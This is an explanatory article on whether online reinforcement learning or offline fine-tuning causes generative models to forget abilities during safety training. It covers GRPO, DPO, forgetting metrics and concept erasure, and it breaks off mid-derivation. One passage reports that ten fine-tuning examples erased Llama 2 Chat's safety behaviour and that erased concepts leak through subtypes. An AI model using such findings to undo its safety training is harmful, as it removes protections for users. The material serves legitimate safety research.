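# Online Reinforcement Learning and Offline Synthetic-Data Fine-Tuning for Safety: Which Makes Generative Models Forget, and Why

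## Two ways of making a generative model safer

The preprint *SafeDiffusion-R1* (Kumar, Deria et al., 2026) claims that training a text-to-image generator for safety on data prepared in advance causes catastrophic forgetting, in which the generator loses abilities the training was not meant to change. It also claims that reinforcement learning on images the generator produces during training removes unsafe content without that loss.

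Both approaches start from a base model, meaning the model before the training discussed here. Developers train image generators and chatbots on vast collections of web pages and pictures, and the resulting models can produce sexual images, violent scenes or instructions for crimes. Developers could filter the data and retrain from scratch, but this is very expensive. They could also screen the outputs with a separate filter, but anyone who has a copy of the model can switch the filter off. Training the existing model further avoids both problems, but it may damage abilities that developers want to keep.

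### Policies, examples and pairs

For a prompt $x$, a generative model assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ to every possible output $y$, where $\theta$ is the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains on scores, call this distribution a policy. A language model writes its output in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it.

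Training shifts probability from some outputs to others. A model uses the same weights for every prompt, so training it on one prompt also changes its answers to others, which makes forgetting possible.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of given example outputs. For safety, the examples might pair a request for bomb-making instructions with a refusal, or a sexual prompt with a picture of a clothed person. The training minimizes the loss

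$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of examples. Each step moves the weights along $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the direction that makes the example more probable. (With a diffusion model, practitioners add noise to the example picture and train the network to predict that noise, which serves the same end.) The loss has no term for outputs to avoid. Unsafe outputs become rarer only because the safe ones take over their share of the probability.

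Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) does include outputs to avoid. It trains on pairs, each with a preferred output $y_c$ and a rejected output $y_r$ for the same prompt. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, gives the loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(g_c - g_r)\big)\right], \qquad g_i = \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x).$$

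Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before training, $\beta$ is a setting the developer chooses, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The quantity $g_c$ is the logarithm of the factor by which the preferred output's probability has changed since training began, and $g_r$ is the same for the rejected output. A DPO step raises the probability of the preferred output and lowers that of the rejected one, both with a weight $w$ that starts at 0.5 and shrinks as $g_c - g_r$ grows. With $\beta = 0.1$, $w$ shrinks slowly, dropping to 0.1 only once the preferred output has gained on the rejected one by a factor of about 3.5 billion. Over an answer of 300 tokens, a change of about 8 percent in the probability of each token is enough to produce that factor.

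The DPO loss depends only on how much more likely the model makes the preferred output than the rejected one. Lambert points out that DPO often lowers the probability of both, the rejected one by more, which shifts probability to outputs that are not in the data. How much harm this does in practice is not well known.

### A policy-gradient step

Reinforcement learning needs no example outputs, only a reward $r(x,y)$, a score for whatever the model produces. The aim is to raise the average reward over the model's own outputs. The reward may come from a program that nobody can differentiate, but this does not matter, because $\nabla \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla \log \pi_\theta$ and therefore

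$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

The right-hand side is an average over the current model's outputs, so the training program can estimate it from a handful of samples. In one policy-gradient step, the program draws some outputs, scores them, and computes the direction in weight space that would make each output more probable. It moves the weights along each direction in proportion to that output's score, then draws new outputs from the changed model.

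Using raw scores makes the training steps noisy. If every output scores between 7 and 9, every step raises the probability of whichever outputs were sampled, and only the small differences in score distinguish better outputs from worse ones. Subtracting a baseline, which is a number that does not depend on the particular output, reduces the noise without changing the expected step. The score minus the baseline is called the advantage.

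The gradients used in SFT, DPO and policy-gradient methods all contain the term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$. SFT multiplies it by 1 for outputs from a fixed dataset. DPO multiplies it by $\beta w$ for preferred outputs and $-\beta w$ for rejected ones. Policy-gradient methods multiply it by the advantage for outputs just sampled from the model. The methods therefore differ in where the outputs come from and in the sign and size of the multiplier, and an experiment that compares SFT with reinforcement learning changes both unless its designers hold one fixed.

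### GRPO with four images

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), for years the standard policy-gradient method for language models, trains a second network to predict the baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for mathematical reasoning and which Kumar and colleagues apply to images, does without that network. It draws several outputs for the same prompt and compares them with one another:

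$$A_k = \frac{r_k - \bar r}{s + \delta},$$

where $\bar r$ is the mean reward of the group, $s$ its standard deviation and $\delta$ a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Suppose that a generator draws four images for one prompt, and that they score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. The mean is 0.4. The deviations from it are −0.2, 0, 0 and 0.2, the average of their squares is 0.02, and the standard deviation is the square root of that, 0.141. Dividing each deviation by 0.141 gives advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. (Software that divides the sum of squares by three instead of four gets a standard deviation of 0.163 and advantages of ±1.22. The signs stay the same.)

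The advantage of 1.41 moves the weights to make the 0.6 image more probable for this prompt, and the advantage of −1.41 moves them to make the 0.2 image less probable. The two images with an advantage of zero contribute nothing to the step, however good or bad they are, because GRPO compares each image only with its group and their scores are average. If all four images had scored 0.4, all four advantages would be zero and the prompt would give no training signal. This is a problem for safety training, because a prompt whose images are all equally unsafe gives no signal until one image scores better than the rest.

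Scores of 0.49, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51 would give the same advantages as those in the example, apart from the effect of $\delta$. Kumar and colleagues consider this a strength because unsafe prompts tend to produce larger and more variable rewards than harmless ones and would otherwise dominate training. But Lambert points out that a group whose members barely differ can change the weights as much as one whose members differ greatly. Some later variants of GRPO leave out the division for that reason.

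Drawing outputs is expensive, so most implementations take several steps on each batch. After the first step the weights have changed, and the batch comes from a slightly older model, $\pi_{\text{old}}$. GRPO corrects for this with the ratio $\rho = \pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{old}}$, which starts at 1, and it borrows a brake from PPO:

$$\min\left(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\right).$$

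Once a favoured output has become more probable by the fraction $\varepsilon$, or a disfavoured output less probable by that fraction, its term becomes constant and no longer affects the update. Lambert's sample code sets $\varepsilon$ to 0.2 for each token. SafeDiffusion-R1 sets it to 0.0001 for each step of image generation, so a step's term stops affecting the update after a change of only 0.01%.

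### Three distinctions

Writers on forgetting often conflate three distinctions. The first is between offline training, which uses a data set completed before training starts, and online training, which generates and scores new outputs as it proceeds. The second is between on-policy outputs, which the model has just produced in its current state, and off-policy outputs, which come from an earlier state, another model or a person. The third is between synthetic and human-made data. In his course slides *Lecture 7*, Lambert counts as synthetic any training data that another AI model generated at least in part. The outputs of the model being trained are also synthetic.

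| Training | Data complete beforehand? | Outputs from the current model? | Maker of the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on refusals that people wrote | yes | no | people |
| SFT on a stronger model's answers | yes | no | another model |
| SFT on the base model's own best answers | yes | at the first step only | the model itself |
| DPO on a stored set of pairs | yes | usually not | people or models |
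| Online DPO | no | yes | the model itself |
| GRPO | no | yes, or nearly | the model itself |

Rejection sampling, or SFT on the model's own best answers, shows why the distinctions need separating. The model generates perhaps ten to thirty answers to each prompt, a reward model selects the best, and the same model is fine-tuned on them. These data are synthetic and offline, but they start out close to the model's usual outputs and diverge from them only as training changes the weights.

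Online methods are seldom strictly on-policy. Policy-gradient theory assumes fresh outputs for every step, but Lambert reports that one to four steps per batch are common. Lambert also reports that large systems generate text on some machines while updating the weights on others, so the text always comes from a slightly outdated model. SafeDiffusion-R1 makes three passes over each batch of images.

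The preprint uses these terms loosely. It contrasts its method with approaches that generate synthetic data offline, but its own training images are also synthetic, so only "offline" distinguishes the two. Kumar and colleagues also list DDPO, an earlier reinforcement learning method for image generators, as offline in a comparison table, but elsewhere they describe it as an adaptation of PPO, which trains on recent samples. A comparison with DDPO would therefore be between two online methods.

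### Distance between two models

To say that training has moved a model far from its base, one needs a measure of distance between probability distributions. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p}\left[\log \frac{p(z)}{q(z)}\right], \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\left[\log \frac{q(z)}{p(z)}\right].$$

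It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The order of the distributions matters because the average is over samples from the first one.

The divergence between the base and trained models depends on which comes first. For example, a base model might respond to a prompt by drawing a clothed figure 90 percent of the time and a nude one 10 percent of the time, and safety training might change these shares to 99 and 1 percent. With the base model first, the divergence is 0.9 log(0.9/0.99) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.01), or about 0.144 in natural logarithms. With the trained model first, it is about 0.071. If training eliminates the nude figures entirely, the divergence with the base model first becomes infinite, because the trained model gives zero probability to something the base model still produces. With the trained model first, it is only about 0.105.

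SFT and reinforcement learning also minimize KL divergences with the arguments in opposite orders. If the examples come from a source with distribution $q$, the SFT loss equals the entropy of $q$, which training cannot change, plus $D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$. Lambert calls this divergence forward KL. It penalizes the model heavily for giving little probability to anything the source might produce, so the model has to cover the source's whole range, however far that is from what the model already tends to produce.

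Reinforcement learning on language models often adds a penalty to the reward, with the model in training placed first:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

A few lines of algebra turn this into the task of minimizing $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*)$, a reverse KL, where

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

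and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. DPO starts from the same formula. The ideal policy $\pi^*$ is the base model with its outputs reweighted by reward, and an output that the base model never produces stays at zero however high its reward. In the example, give the clothed figure a reward of 1 and the nude one a reward of 0. With $\beta = 0.5$ the ideal share of nude figures falls from 10 percent to 1.5 percent, and with $\beta = 0.1$ to about five in a million.

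Standard GRPO includes this KL penalty, so when a GRPO model stays near its base, the cause may be the penalty rather than the sampling. SafeDiffusion-R1 also uses a KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.5. Kumar and colleagues say it keeps the model from drifting too far from the previous iteration. Such a penalty would limit how much the model changes at each iteration but still let its total distance from the base model grow.

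### Denoising as a series of actions

GRPO has to know how probable each output is, and for an image the answer is less obvious than for text. A diffusion model, such as the Stable Diffusion v1.4 that Kumar and colleagues train, starts from an array of random numbers, $z_T$, and removes noise from it in steps until it reaches $z_0$, which a decoder turns into the picture. SafeDiffusion-R1 takes 50 steps. At each one, the network predicts the noise in the current array $z_t$. From the prediction the sampling program computes a mean $\mu_\theta(z_t, t, c)$ for the next array, where $c$ is the prompt, and then adds a little fresh noise of size $\sigma_t$. The next array is therefore a draw from a normal distribution around that mean, and its log-probability is

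$$\log p_\theta(z_{t-1} \mid z_t, c) = -\frac{1}{2\sigma_t^2}\,\lVert z_{t-1} - \mu_\theta(z_t, t, c)\rVert^2 + \text{const}.$$

In reinforcement learning terms, the state consists of the half-finished array, the step number and the prompt. The action is the next array, which corresponds to the next token in a language model. The reward comes only when the picture is complete, and every step leading to that picture gets the same advantage.

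According to the formula, the update pulls the predicted mean at each step towards the array that the sampler drew if the image has an advantage of 1.41, and pushes it away if the advantage is −1.41. The random noise makes the images vary, and the advantages determine which variations the network learns to produce more often. In SafeDiffusion-R1, all the images in a group start from the same $z_T$, so they differ only through the noise that the sampler adds during sampling.

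Many samplers add no noise after the start. With $\sigma_t = 0$, each array is fully determined by the previous one, so the formula divides by zero and there are no random choices to reinforce. Kumar and colleagues therefore train with a sampler that keeps adding noise. They update on the last 40 of the 50 steps and skip the earliest, noisiest ones. Adding up the log-probabilities of the steps gives the log-probability of one path from noise to picture. The policy gradient does not require the probability of the picture itself, which nobody can compute because it is a sum over all the paths that lead to that picture.

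The KL penalty also carries over to image models. At a given step, the two models' outputs are normal distributions with the same $\sigma_t$, so the divergence between them is the scaled squared gap between their predictions, $\lVert \mu_\theta - \mu_{\text{ref}} \rVert^2 / 2\sigma_t^2$. Swapping the two models doesn't change the divergence for a single step, but it does over a whole path, because the models pass through different half-finished images.

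### The claim in four premises

Kumar and colleagues' main argument against offline training is that fixed data cannot follow the unsafe content that emerges as the model changes. This is a reason to expect online training to remove more unsafe content, but it has no bearing on whether the model keeps its other abilities. On forgetting, they say that training on the model's current samples reduces the mismatch between data and model, and so preserves what the model could do before. This claim depends on four premises, any of which could fail while the others hold.

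1. Offline safety training costs general quality. "Offline" covers SFT, DPO and several other methods, and the cost may be large for some of them and negligible for others.

2. The cost arises because the data do not come from the current model. SFT also lacks outputs to avoid, and it usually lacks a KL penalty. To test this premise, an experiment has to change the source of the data and hold the rest fixed.

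3. Sampling from the current model keeps it near the base model. A model can only draw outputs to which it already gives some probability, so each step reweights existing behaviour and imports nothing foreign. But each step stays near the model of a moment ago, and many small steps in one direction can still lead a long way from the base.

4. All this holds for safety training and for image generators. Most of the controlled experiments trained language models on tasks other than safety, where the new skill could in principle sit beside the old ones. Safety training sets out to remove something that the base model does readily, so on unsafe prompts some distance from the base model is the purpose of the exercise.

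## What counts as forgetting

A model forgets when it loses an ability that its training was not supposed to change. If a developer trains an image generator to stop drawing nudes, losing that ability is intended and does not count as forgetting. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) draws this distinction for concept erasure, which changes a generator's weights so that it no longer produces a given kind of content. The paper puts the target concept and everything that falls under it into an erase set, and all other concepts into a preserve set. If the target is "car", then "small red car" belongs to the erase set and "bus" to the preserve set, so a generator trained to stop drawing cars has forgotten something if it can no longer draw buses.

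People have to choose what counts as the content to be removed, because no measurement can determine it. Someone removing nudity from a model, for example, has to decide whether that includes swimwear or anatomical drawings. They have to decide before training, because afterwards it is tempting to call any damage intended.

### Gain and drop

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, a study of language models, use two numbers. Let $\mathcal{A}(\pi, \mathcal{T})$ be the accuracy of model $\pi$ on task $\mathcal{T}$, let $\pi_0$ be the base model and $\pi$ the trained one, and let $\mathcal{T}'_1, \dots, \mathcal{T}'_M$ be tasks outside the target. The target gain and the non-target drop are

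$$\Delta_g = \mathcal{A}(\pi, \mathcal{T}) - \mathcal{A}(\pi_0, \mathcal{T}), \qquad \Delta_d = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\Big[\mathcal{A}(\pi_0, \mathcal{T}'_j) - \mathcal{A}(\pi, \mathcal{T}'_j)\Big].$$

Chen and colleagues train on skills such as arithmetic and count two safety tests among the non-target tasks. In safety training, safety is the target, so $\Delta_g$ is the rise in the share of unsafe prompts that get a safe output. $\Delta_d$ covers everything else, including what language-model researchers call the alignment tax.

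Because $\Delta_d$ is an average, it can hide losses on individual tests, so the individual results matter as much as the mean. For example, if one test improves by 20 points and four others fall by 5 points each, $\Delta_d$ is zero.

*Reward Incremental Learning in Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) uses a different formula for a generator trained on several rewards in turn. It compares the final model with the best earlier version, so losing a skill learned halfway through also counts as forgetting. After a single round of safety training, the two formulas give the same result for any ability for which the base model was the best version.

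### Refusals, damaged neighbours and changed defaults

Over-refusal means rejecting a harmless request that resembles a harmful one. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested five image systems on harmless prompts, drawn from a set of 4,600, and on 1,785 harmful ones. One harmless prompt asked for a tutorial on blowing things up with fireworks in the game Minecraft. The paper counted an error message or a blacked-out picture as a refusal. The web version of DALL-E 3 refused 88 percent of the harmless prompts about individuals' privacy, while Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large refused none. Systems that handled harmful prompts more safely also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.898.

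Cheng and colleagues left out models made safer by fine-tuning, and some of the refusals in their study came from filters around the generator. Stable Diffusion's filter, for example, checks a picture after the model has drawn it, so a refusal doesn't show that the weights have lost anything. A fine-tuned generator without a filter always draws something, and an unrelated picture drawn for a harmless prompt adds to $\Delta_d$. A language model can refuse a question that it could still answer, so its refusal rate should be reported separately from the quality of the answers it gives.

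Damage to harmless concepts near the target counts as forgetting under the definition above. In *Erasing More Than Intended?*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) removed "koala" from Stable Diffusion and found that it could no longer draw a tree kangaroo properly. In their tests on subtypes, such as removing "goldfish" and asking for guppies and koi, the Receler method reduced accuracy on the concepts to be kept from 92.1 percent to 36.7 percent. Saha and colleagues also found the most damage close to the target. A general test of image quality can miss such losses because few of its prompts fall near the target. A test of nudity removal therefore needs plenty of prompts for subjects such as clothed people and beaches.

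Changes of style and losses of variety are harder to classify. If the prompt is only "a car", the model has to choose a colour, and training may change that choice. *DefaultShift* (2026) found that generators altered to run faster had different default colours and backgrounds. Naming the colour in the prompt sharply reduced the shift, so the altered generators could still largely produce the colours requested. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) measures unrequested style directly by having a vision-language model answer four yes-or-no questions about every picture.

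The same check works for variety. A generator that now draws every doctor as a man has narrowed its outputs, but if it still draws a woman when the prompt asks for a female doctor, it has kept the ability and changed only its default. Users may mind either change, but only losing the ability counts as forgetting here.

### Comparing methods at equal gain

A model that gets no further training has a drop of zero, and gentle training usually comes close to that, so a small drop is impressive only alongside a substantial gain on the target task. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned language models on their own correct answers at two learning rates, which control the size of each training step. The smaller rate caused less forgetting, but the models did not reach the same target accuracy as at the larger rate, even with ten passes over the data instead of two.

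Erasure results have the same problem. In Amara and colleagues' tests of two erasure methods on objects that look alike, accuracy on the harmless look-alikes fell from 85.0 percent to 82.7 percent after UCE and to 65.4 percent after Receler. But the generator still drew the supposedly erased object 41.8 percent of the time after UCE, compared with 8.1 percent after Receler. UCE may have preserved the look-alikes better because of its design, or only because it erased less.

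A Pareto frontier helps to separate these explanations. Plot each trained model as a point, with target performance on one axis and retained ability on the other. A point is on the frontier if no other point is at least as good on both axes and better on one. Saha and colleagues' results for six methods on Stable Diffusion v1.4, with CLIP (a network that matches pictures to text) as the checker, provide an example:

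| Method | Erased concepts still drawn (%) | Other concepts drawn correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 92.7 | 92.2 |
| UCE | 30.0 | 66.9 |
| RECE | 23.1 | 57.6 |
| AdvUnlearn | 24.7 | 54.9 |
| MACE | 28.7 | 55.5 |
| ESD | 32.8 | 53.9 |
| SPM | 34.4 | 53.3 |

Of the six methods, only UCE and RECE are on the frontier. RECE beats AdvUnlearn and MACE on both removal and retained ability, and UCE beats ESD and SPM on both. Choosing between UCE and RECE means deciding how much retained ability to give up for seven more points of removal. The other three checkers that Saha and colleagues used give the same frontier. However, each method appears only once, at its default settings, and a better-tuned ESD might score differently.

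In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a small language model on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools. They trained dozens of versions with different settings for both SFT and reinforcement learning, and measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks. Plotting forgetting against accuracy on the new task gives each method a curve instead of a single point, and the fair comparison is the gap between the curves at the same accuracy.

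These frontiers can also favor the method with more runs, because a frontier keeps the best results and each run is another chance at a lucky score. That may put reinforcement learning at a disadvantage, since its runs usually take more compute. In *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite*, the noise in a benchmark score based on one image per prompt was about 1.3 points for one image generator and 2.4 for another, so a one-point drop on such a test could be chance. Averaging four images per prompt roughly halved the noise.

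### What the image scores measure

Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares a collection of generated pictures with a collection of photographs. Inception-v3, a network trained to recognize objects, turns each picture into 2,048 numbers. FID then compares the means $m$ and covariances $C$ of those numbers for the real (1) and generated (2) pictures:

$$\text{FID} = \lVert m_1 - m_2 \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr} C_1 + \operatorname{Tr} C_2 - 2\operatorname{Tr}\sqrt{C_1 C_2}.$$

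A lower FID is better, but FID doesn't measure whether a picture fits its prompt. It can also miss poor texture or sharpness because, as *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) points out, training for recognition teaches a network to ignore these qualities.

The CLIP score does depend on the prompt. CLIP turns the picture and the prompt into vectors, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them, usually multiplied by 100. Since one number summarizes the whole scene, swapping the colours of two objects may barely change it. A sharp picture and a mediocre one of the same scene can also get similar scores.

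GenEval has 553 prompts, which cover single objects, pairs of objects, counting, colours, positions and the matching of colours to objects (*RAISE*, 2026). A detection program looks for the requested objects and checks their number and position, another model checks the colours, and the score is the share of pictures that pass. GenEval does not test beauty or realism, and the detector makes mistakes. In *EPIC* (2026), GPT-5.5 reviewed 227 pictures that GenEval had failed and judged 190 of them correct. GPT-5.5 can also be wrong, but *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) also reports a substantial gap between GenEval and human preferences and no longer uses GenEval as a main test. If safety training changes a generator's style, the detector may recognize fewer objects, and the lower score would look like forgetting.

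Learned preference scores predict what people would like. The LAION aesthetic predictor is a small network on top of CLIP, trained on 441,000 pictures that people rated from 1 to 10. It doesn't take the prompt as input, so a beautiful picture of the wrong thing scores well. HPSv2 uses both the picture and the prompt, and is a version of CLIP fine-tuned on about 798,000 human choices between pictures.

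A preference score stops being an independent check once a developer trains on it. One experiment in *Reward Incremental Learning in Text-to-Image Generation* trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 for small file size, then for HPSv2 and finally for the aesthetic score, following the gradient of each reward directly. The aesthetic score rose from 5.23 to 7.23, but the CLIP score fell from 25.77 to 18.92 and FID worsened from 71.5 to 124.6.

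### Three awkward cases

Suppose a generator becomes safe by returning a blur for every prompt. A nudity detector finds nothing, so $\Delta_g$ is as large as it can be, and the model would score perfectly on tests that use only unsafe prompts. But it also fails on every harmless prompt, which is an extreme case of forgetting. If it returns a blur only for unsafe prompts, it has forgotten nothing outside the target, though a user who asked for a nude in a library might still have wanted to see the library. A slight blur on every image is harder to notice, because GenEval's detector can still find the objects and FID may barely change. Catching it would take human judges or a visual quality score.

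FID can also worsen without any forgetting. Lee and Pak (2026), in *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, varied only the number of denoising steps in Stable Diffusion 1.5, from 15 to 50. The weights stayed the same, so the model could not have forgotten anything. More steps generally improved the pictures, according to ImageReward, another learned preference score. FID improved when the reference photographs were faces but worsened with COCO, the set of everyday scenes that researchers commonly use to test safety-trained generators.

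Lee and Pak attribute the difference to how scattered the reference photographs are. With COCO, FID followed recall (how much of the photographs' variety the generated pictures cover) more closely than precision (how realistic each picture is). A worse FID after safety training could therefore reflect damaged pictures, less variety or a less photographic style. To distinguish these, researchers need to report precision and recall separately and use prompts that ask for whatever seems to be missing. This ambiguity affects the FID results that Kumar and colleagues report for SafeDiffusion-R1. Their GenEval results need a check for the opposite error, a score that rises for the wrong reason.

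Such a rise can happen when the training prompts resemble the test prompts. GenEval's prompts are short and formulaic, so a developer who trains on prompts like "three dogs" or "a red bench" is training the skills it tests. The score may go up while the generator gets worse at long descriptions or crowded scenes. Under the definition, the tested skills have become part of the target, so the improvement belongs in $\Delta_g$. Counting it in $\Delta_d$ would offset real losses elsewhere. Holding back some prompts from the same collection doesn't solve this, because they test the same skills. Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by training on one task and measuring the drop on others.

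### Abilities that come back

According to *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026), Kotha and colleagues showed in 2024 that a different prompt can restore abilities a language model seems to have lost. A low score on the usual prompts therefore cannot show whether training erased an ability or only made it harder to reach.

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, used invented biographies to distinguish losing knowledge from losing the ability to answer with it. They taught a model facts about 100,000 fictitious people, trained it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps of training on the new people, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100 percent to about 10 percent. They then briefly retrained the model on half of the old questions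 and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100 percent, and it recovered to 96 percent when they retrained the model at the end of training on the new people instead. The retraining data did not contain the answers to the test questions, so the model must have kept them.

Palit and colleagues explain how training can hide a fact without erasing it. In their simplified model, the internal representations of all facts share a common component of strength $\alpha$. An update for new facts therefore also moves the representation $h_a$ of an old fact, approximately at the rate

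$$\dot h_a = -\alpha\,\bar\delta_B,$$

where $\bar\delta_B$ is the average gradient of the error on the new facts. The right-hand side is the same for every old fact, so they all move together and stay distinguishable from one another. But the shift favours the answers common among the new facts, and the model starts giving those instead. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the shared shift in a small transformer, the collapse disappeared. Smaller changes specific to each fact accumulate more slowly, and these cause the lasting loss.

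A hidden ability still counts towards $\Delta_d$, because someone who types an ordinary prompt gets a bad answer whether the ability is hidden or gone. It should be labelled "recoverable", though, because a reworded prompt or a little retraining may restore it. Both experiments concern facts in language models. For image generators, the equivalent test would be to reword the failed prompts, then retrain briefly on examples that don't overlap with the test.

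Safety behaviour can be recoverable too. Zheng and colleagues trained Llama 2 Chat on ten examples that recast it as an absolutely obedient assistant, and its score on a safety test fell from 100 percent to 0. Training on ten examples of refusals brought the score back to about 99 percent. Unsafe content that training seems to have removed may also only be hidden. When Saha and colleagues erased broad categories such as "vehicle", subtypes such as "car" still got through in more than 80 percent of cases across six categories. If a developer accepts success with a reworded prompt as proof that an ability survived, that standard has to apply to unwanted abilities as well.

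## Self-generated training data, stale and fresh

Rejection sampling trains a model on its own best answers. If models forget because their training examples are unlike anything they would produce, this method should reduce forgetting with little compute. Researchers have tested this idea by training language models on tasks such as arithmetic, programming and tool use. They measured safety only as one of the abilities that training might damage.

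### Three sources of answers to the same prompts

Chen and colleagues ran the most direct test, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They trained chat models from the Llama 3 family (1 and 8 billion weights) and the Qwen 2.5 family (1.5 and 7 billion), each on one of three tasks. IFEval tests whether answers follow checkable instructions, such as a word limit. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects. In Countdown, the model has to combine a few numbers into an equation that reaches a target. The training sets held between 10,000 and 13,000 examples.

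Chen and colleagues trained a model on one task, then tested it on the other two, on the mathematics problems in MATH, and on two safety sets, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest. The non-target drop $\Delta_d$ is the average fall in score across these five tests. Because two of the five tests measure safety, a model that stops refusing harmful requests can show a large non-target drop without getting worse at mathematics or general knowledge.

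For ordinary SFT, a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, wrote the answers. For Self-SFT, the base model wrote five answers to each prompt before training began. In both cases, a checking program removed the wrong answers. For GRPO, the model being trained wrote five answers to each prompt and received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The GRPO runs updated the weights immediately after each batch of answers, so the data were strictly on-policy, and used a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.05.

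The two smaller models had these non-target drops, in percentage points:

| Base model | Training task | SFT on the 70B model's answers | Self-SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | IFEval | 26.2 | 6.9 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | MMLU | 28.9 | 34.6 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Countdown | 24.2 | 25.3 | −0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | IFEval | 6.2 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | MMLU | 11.9 | 14.0 | 0.5 |
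| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Countdown | 29.5 | 19.5 | 0.9 |

On IFEval, and for Qwen on Countdown, training on the model's own answers caused less forgetting than training on the larger model's answers. In the other three rows of the table, it caused more. The average drop was about 21 points with the larger model's answers, 17 with the model's own and 0.6 with GRPO, so having the model write its own data removed only a small part of the forgetting.

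For the larger models, the gains on the training task show whether GRPO forgot less simply because it learned less:

| Base model | Training task | SFT gain | SFT drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
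| Qwen 2.5 7B | MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

On Countdown, GRPO gained more than twice as much as SFT and lost nothing. On IFEval, it gained about seven points less than SFT, so part of its advantage there could come from milder training.

SFT also made the model worse at conversation. On AlpacaEval, where a judge compares a model's replies with GPT-4's, Llama 3.1 8B won 41.6 percent of the time before training. After SFT on IFEval, MMLU and Countdown, it won 23.5, 11.6 and 0.0 percent of the time, respectively. After GRPO on the same tasks, it won between 41 and 43 percent. The model trained on Countdown with SFT may be treating every question as an arithmetic puzzle, in which case its ability to converse could be hidden and recoverable.

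The learning rate affects these figures. The smaller models trained at a rate of 0.0001. Cutting it to a tenth reduced both forgetting and learning, the trade-off described in the previous section, so Self-SFT still did not match GRPO. A high rate also does not explain the larger models' losses. They trained at 0.000005, a twentieth of the smaller models' rate, and Llama 3.1 8B still lost between 28 and 39 points with SFT.

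### How self-written data go stale

It may seem odd that a model can damage itself by training on its own correct answers. The gradients show how the two kinds of training come apart. With a reward $r$ of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average update directions of Self-SFT and of a simple policy-gradient method are, up to a constant factor,

$$g_{\text{stale}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}\left[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right], \qquad g_{\text{fresh}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

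The two directions differ only in which model supplies the answers, the base model $\pi_0$ or the current model $\pi_\theta$. At the first step these models are the same, so the directions are identical.

Now suppose that training has gone well and the model answers a certain prompt correctly every time. Then $r = 1$ for every answer it draws, and

$$g_{\text{fresh}} = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

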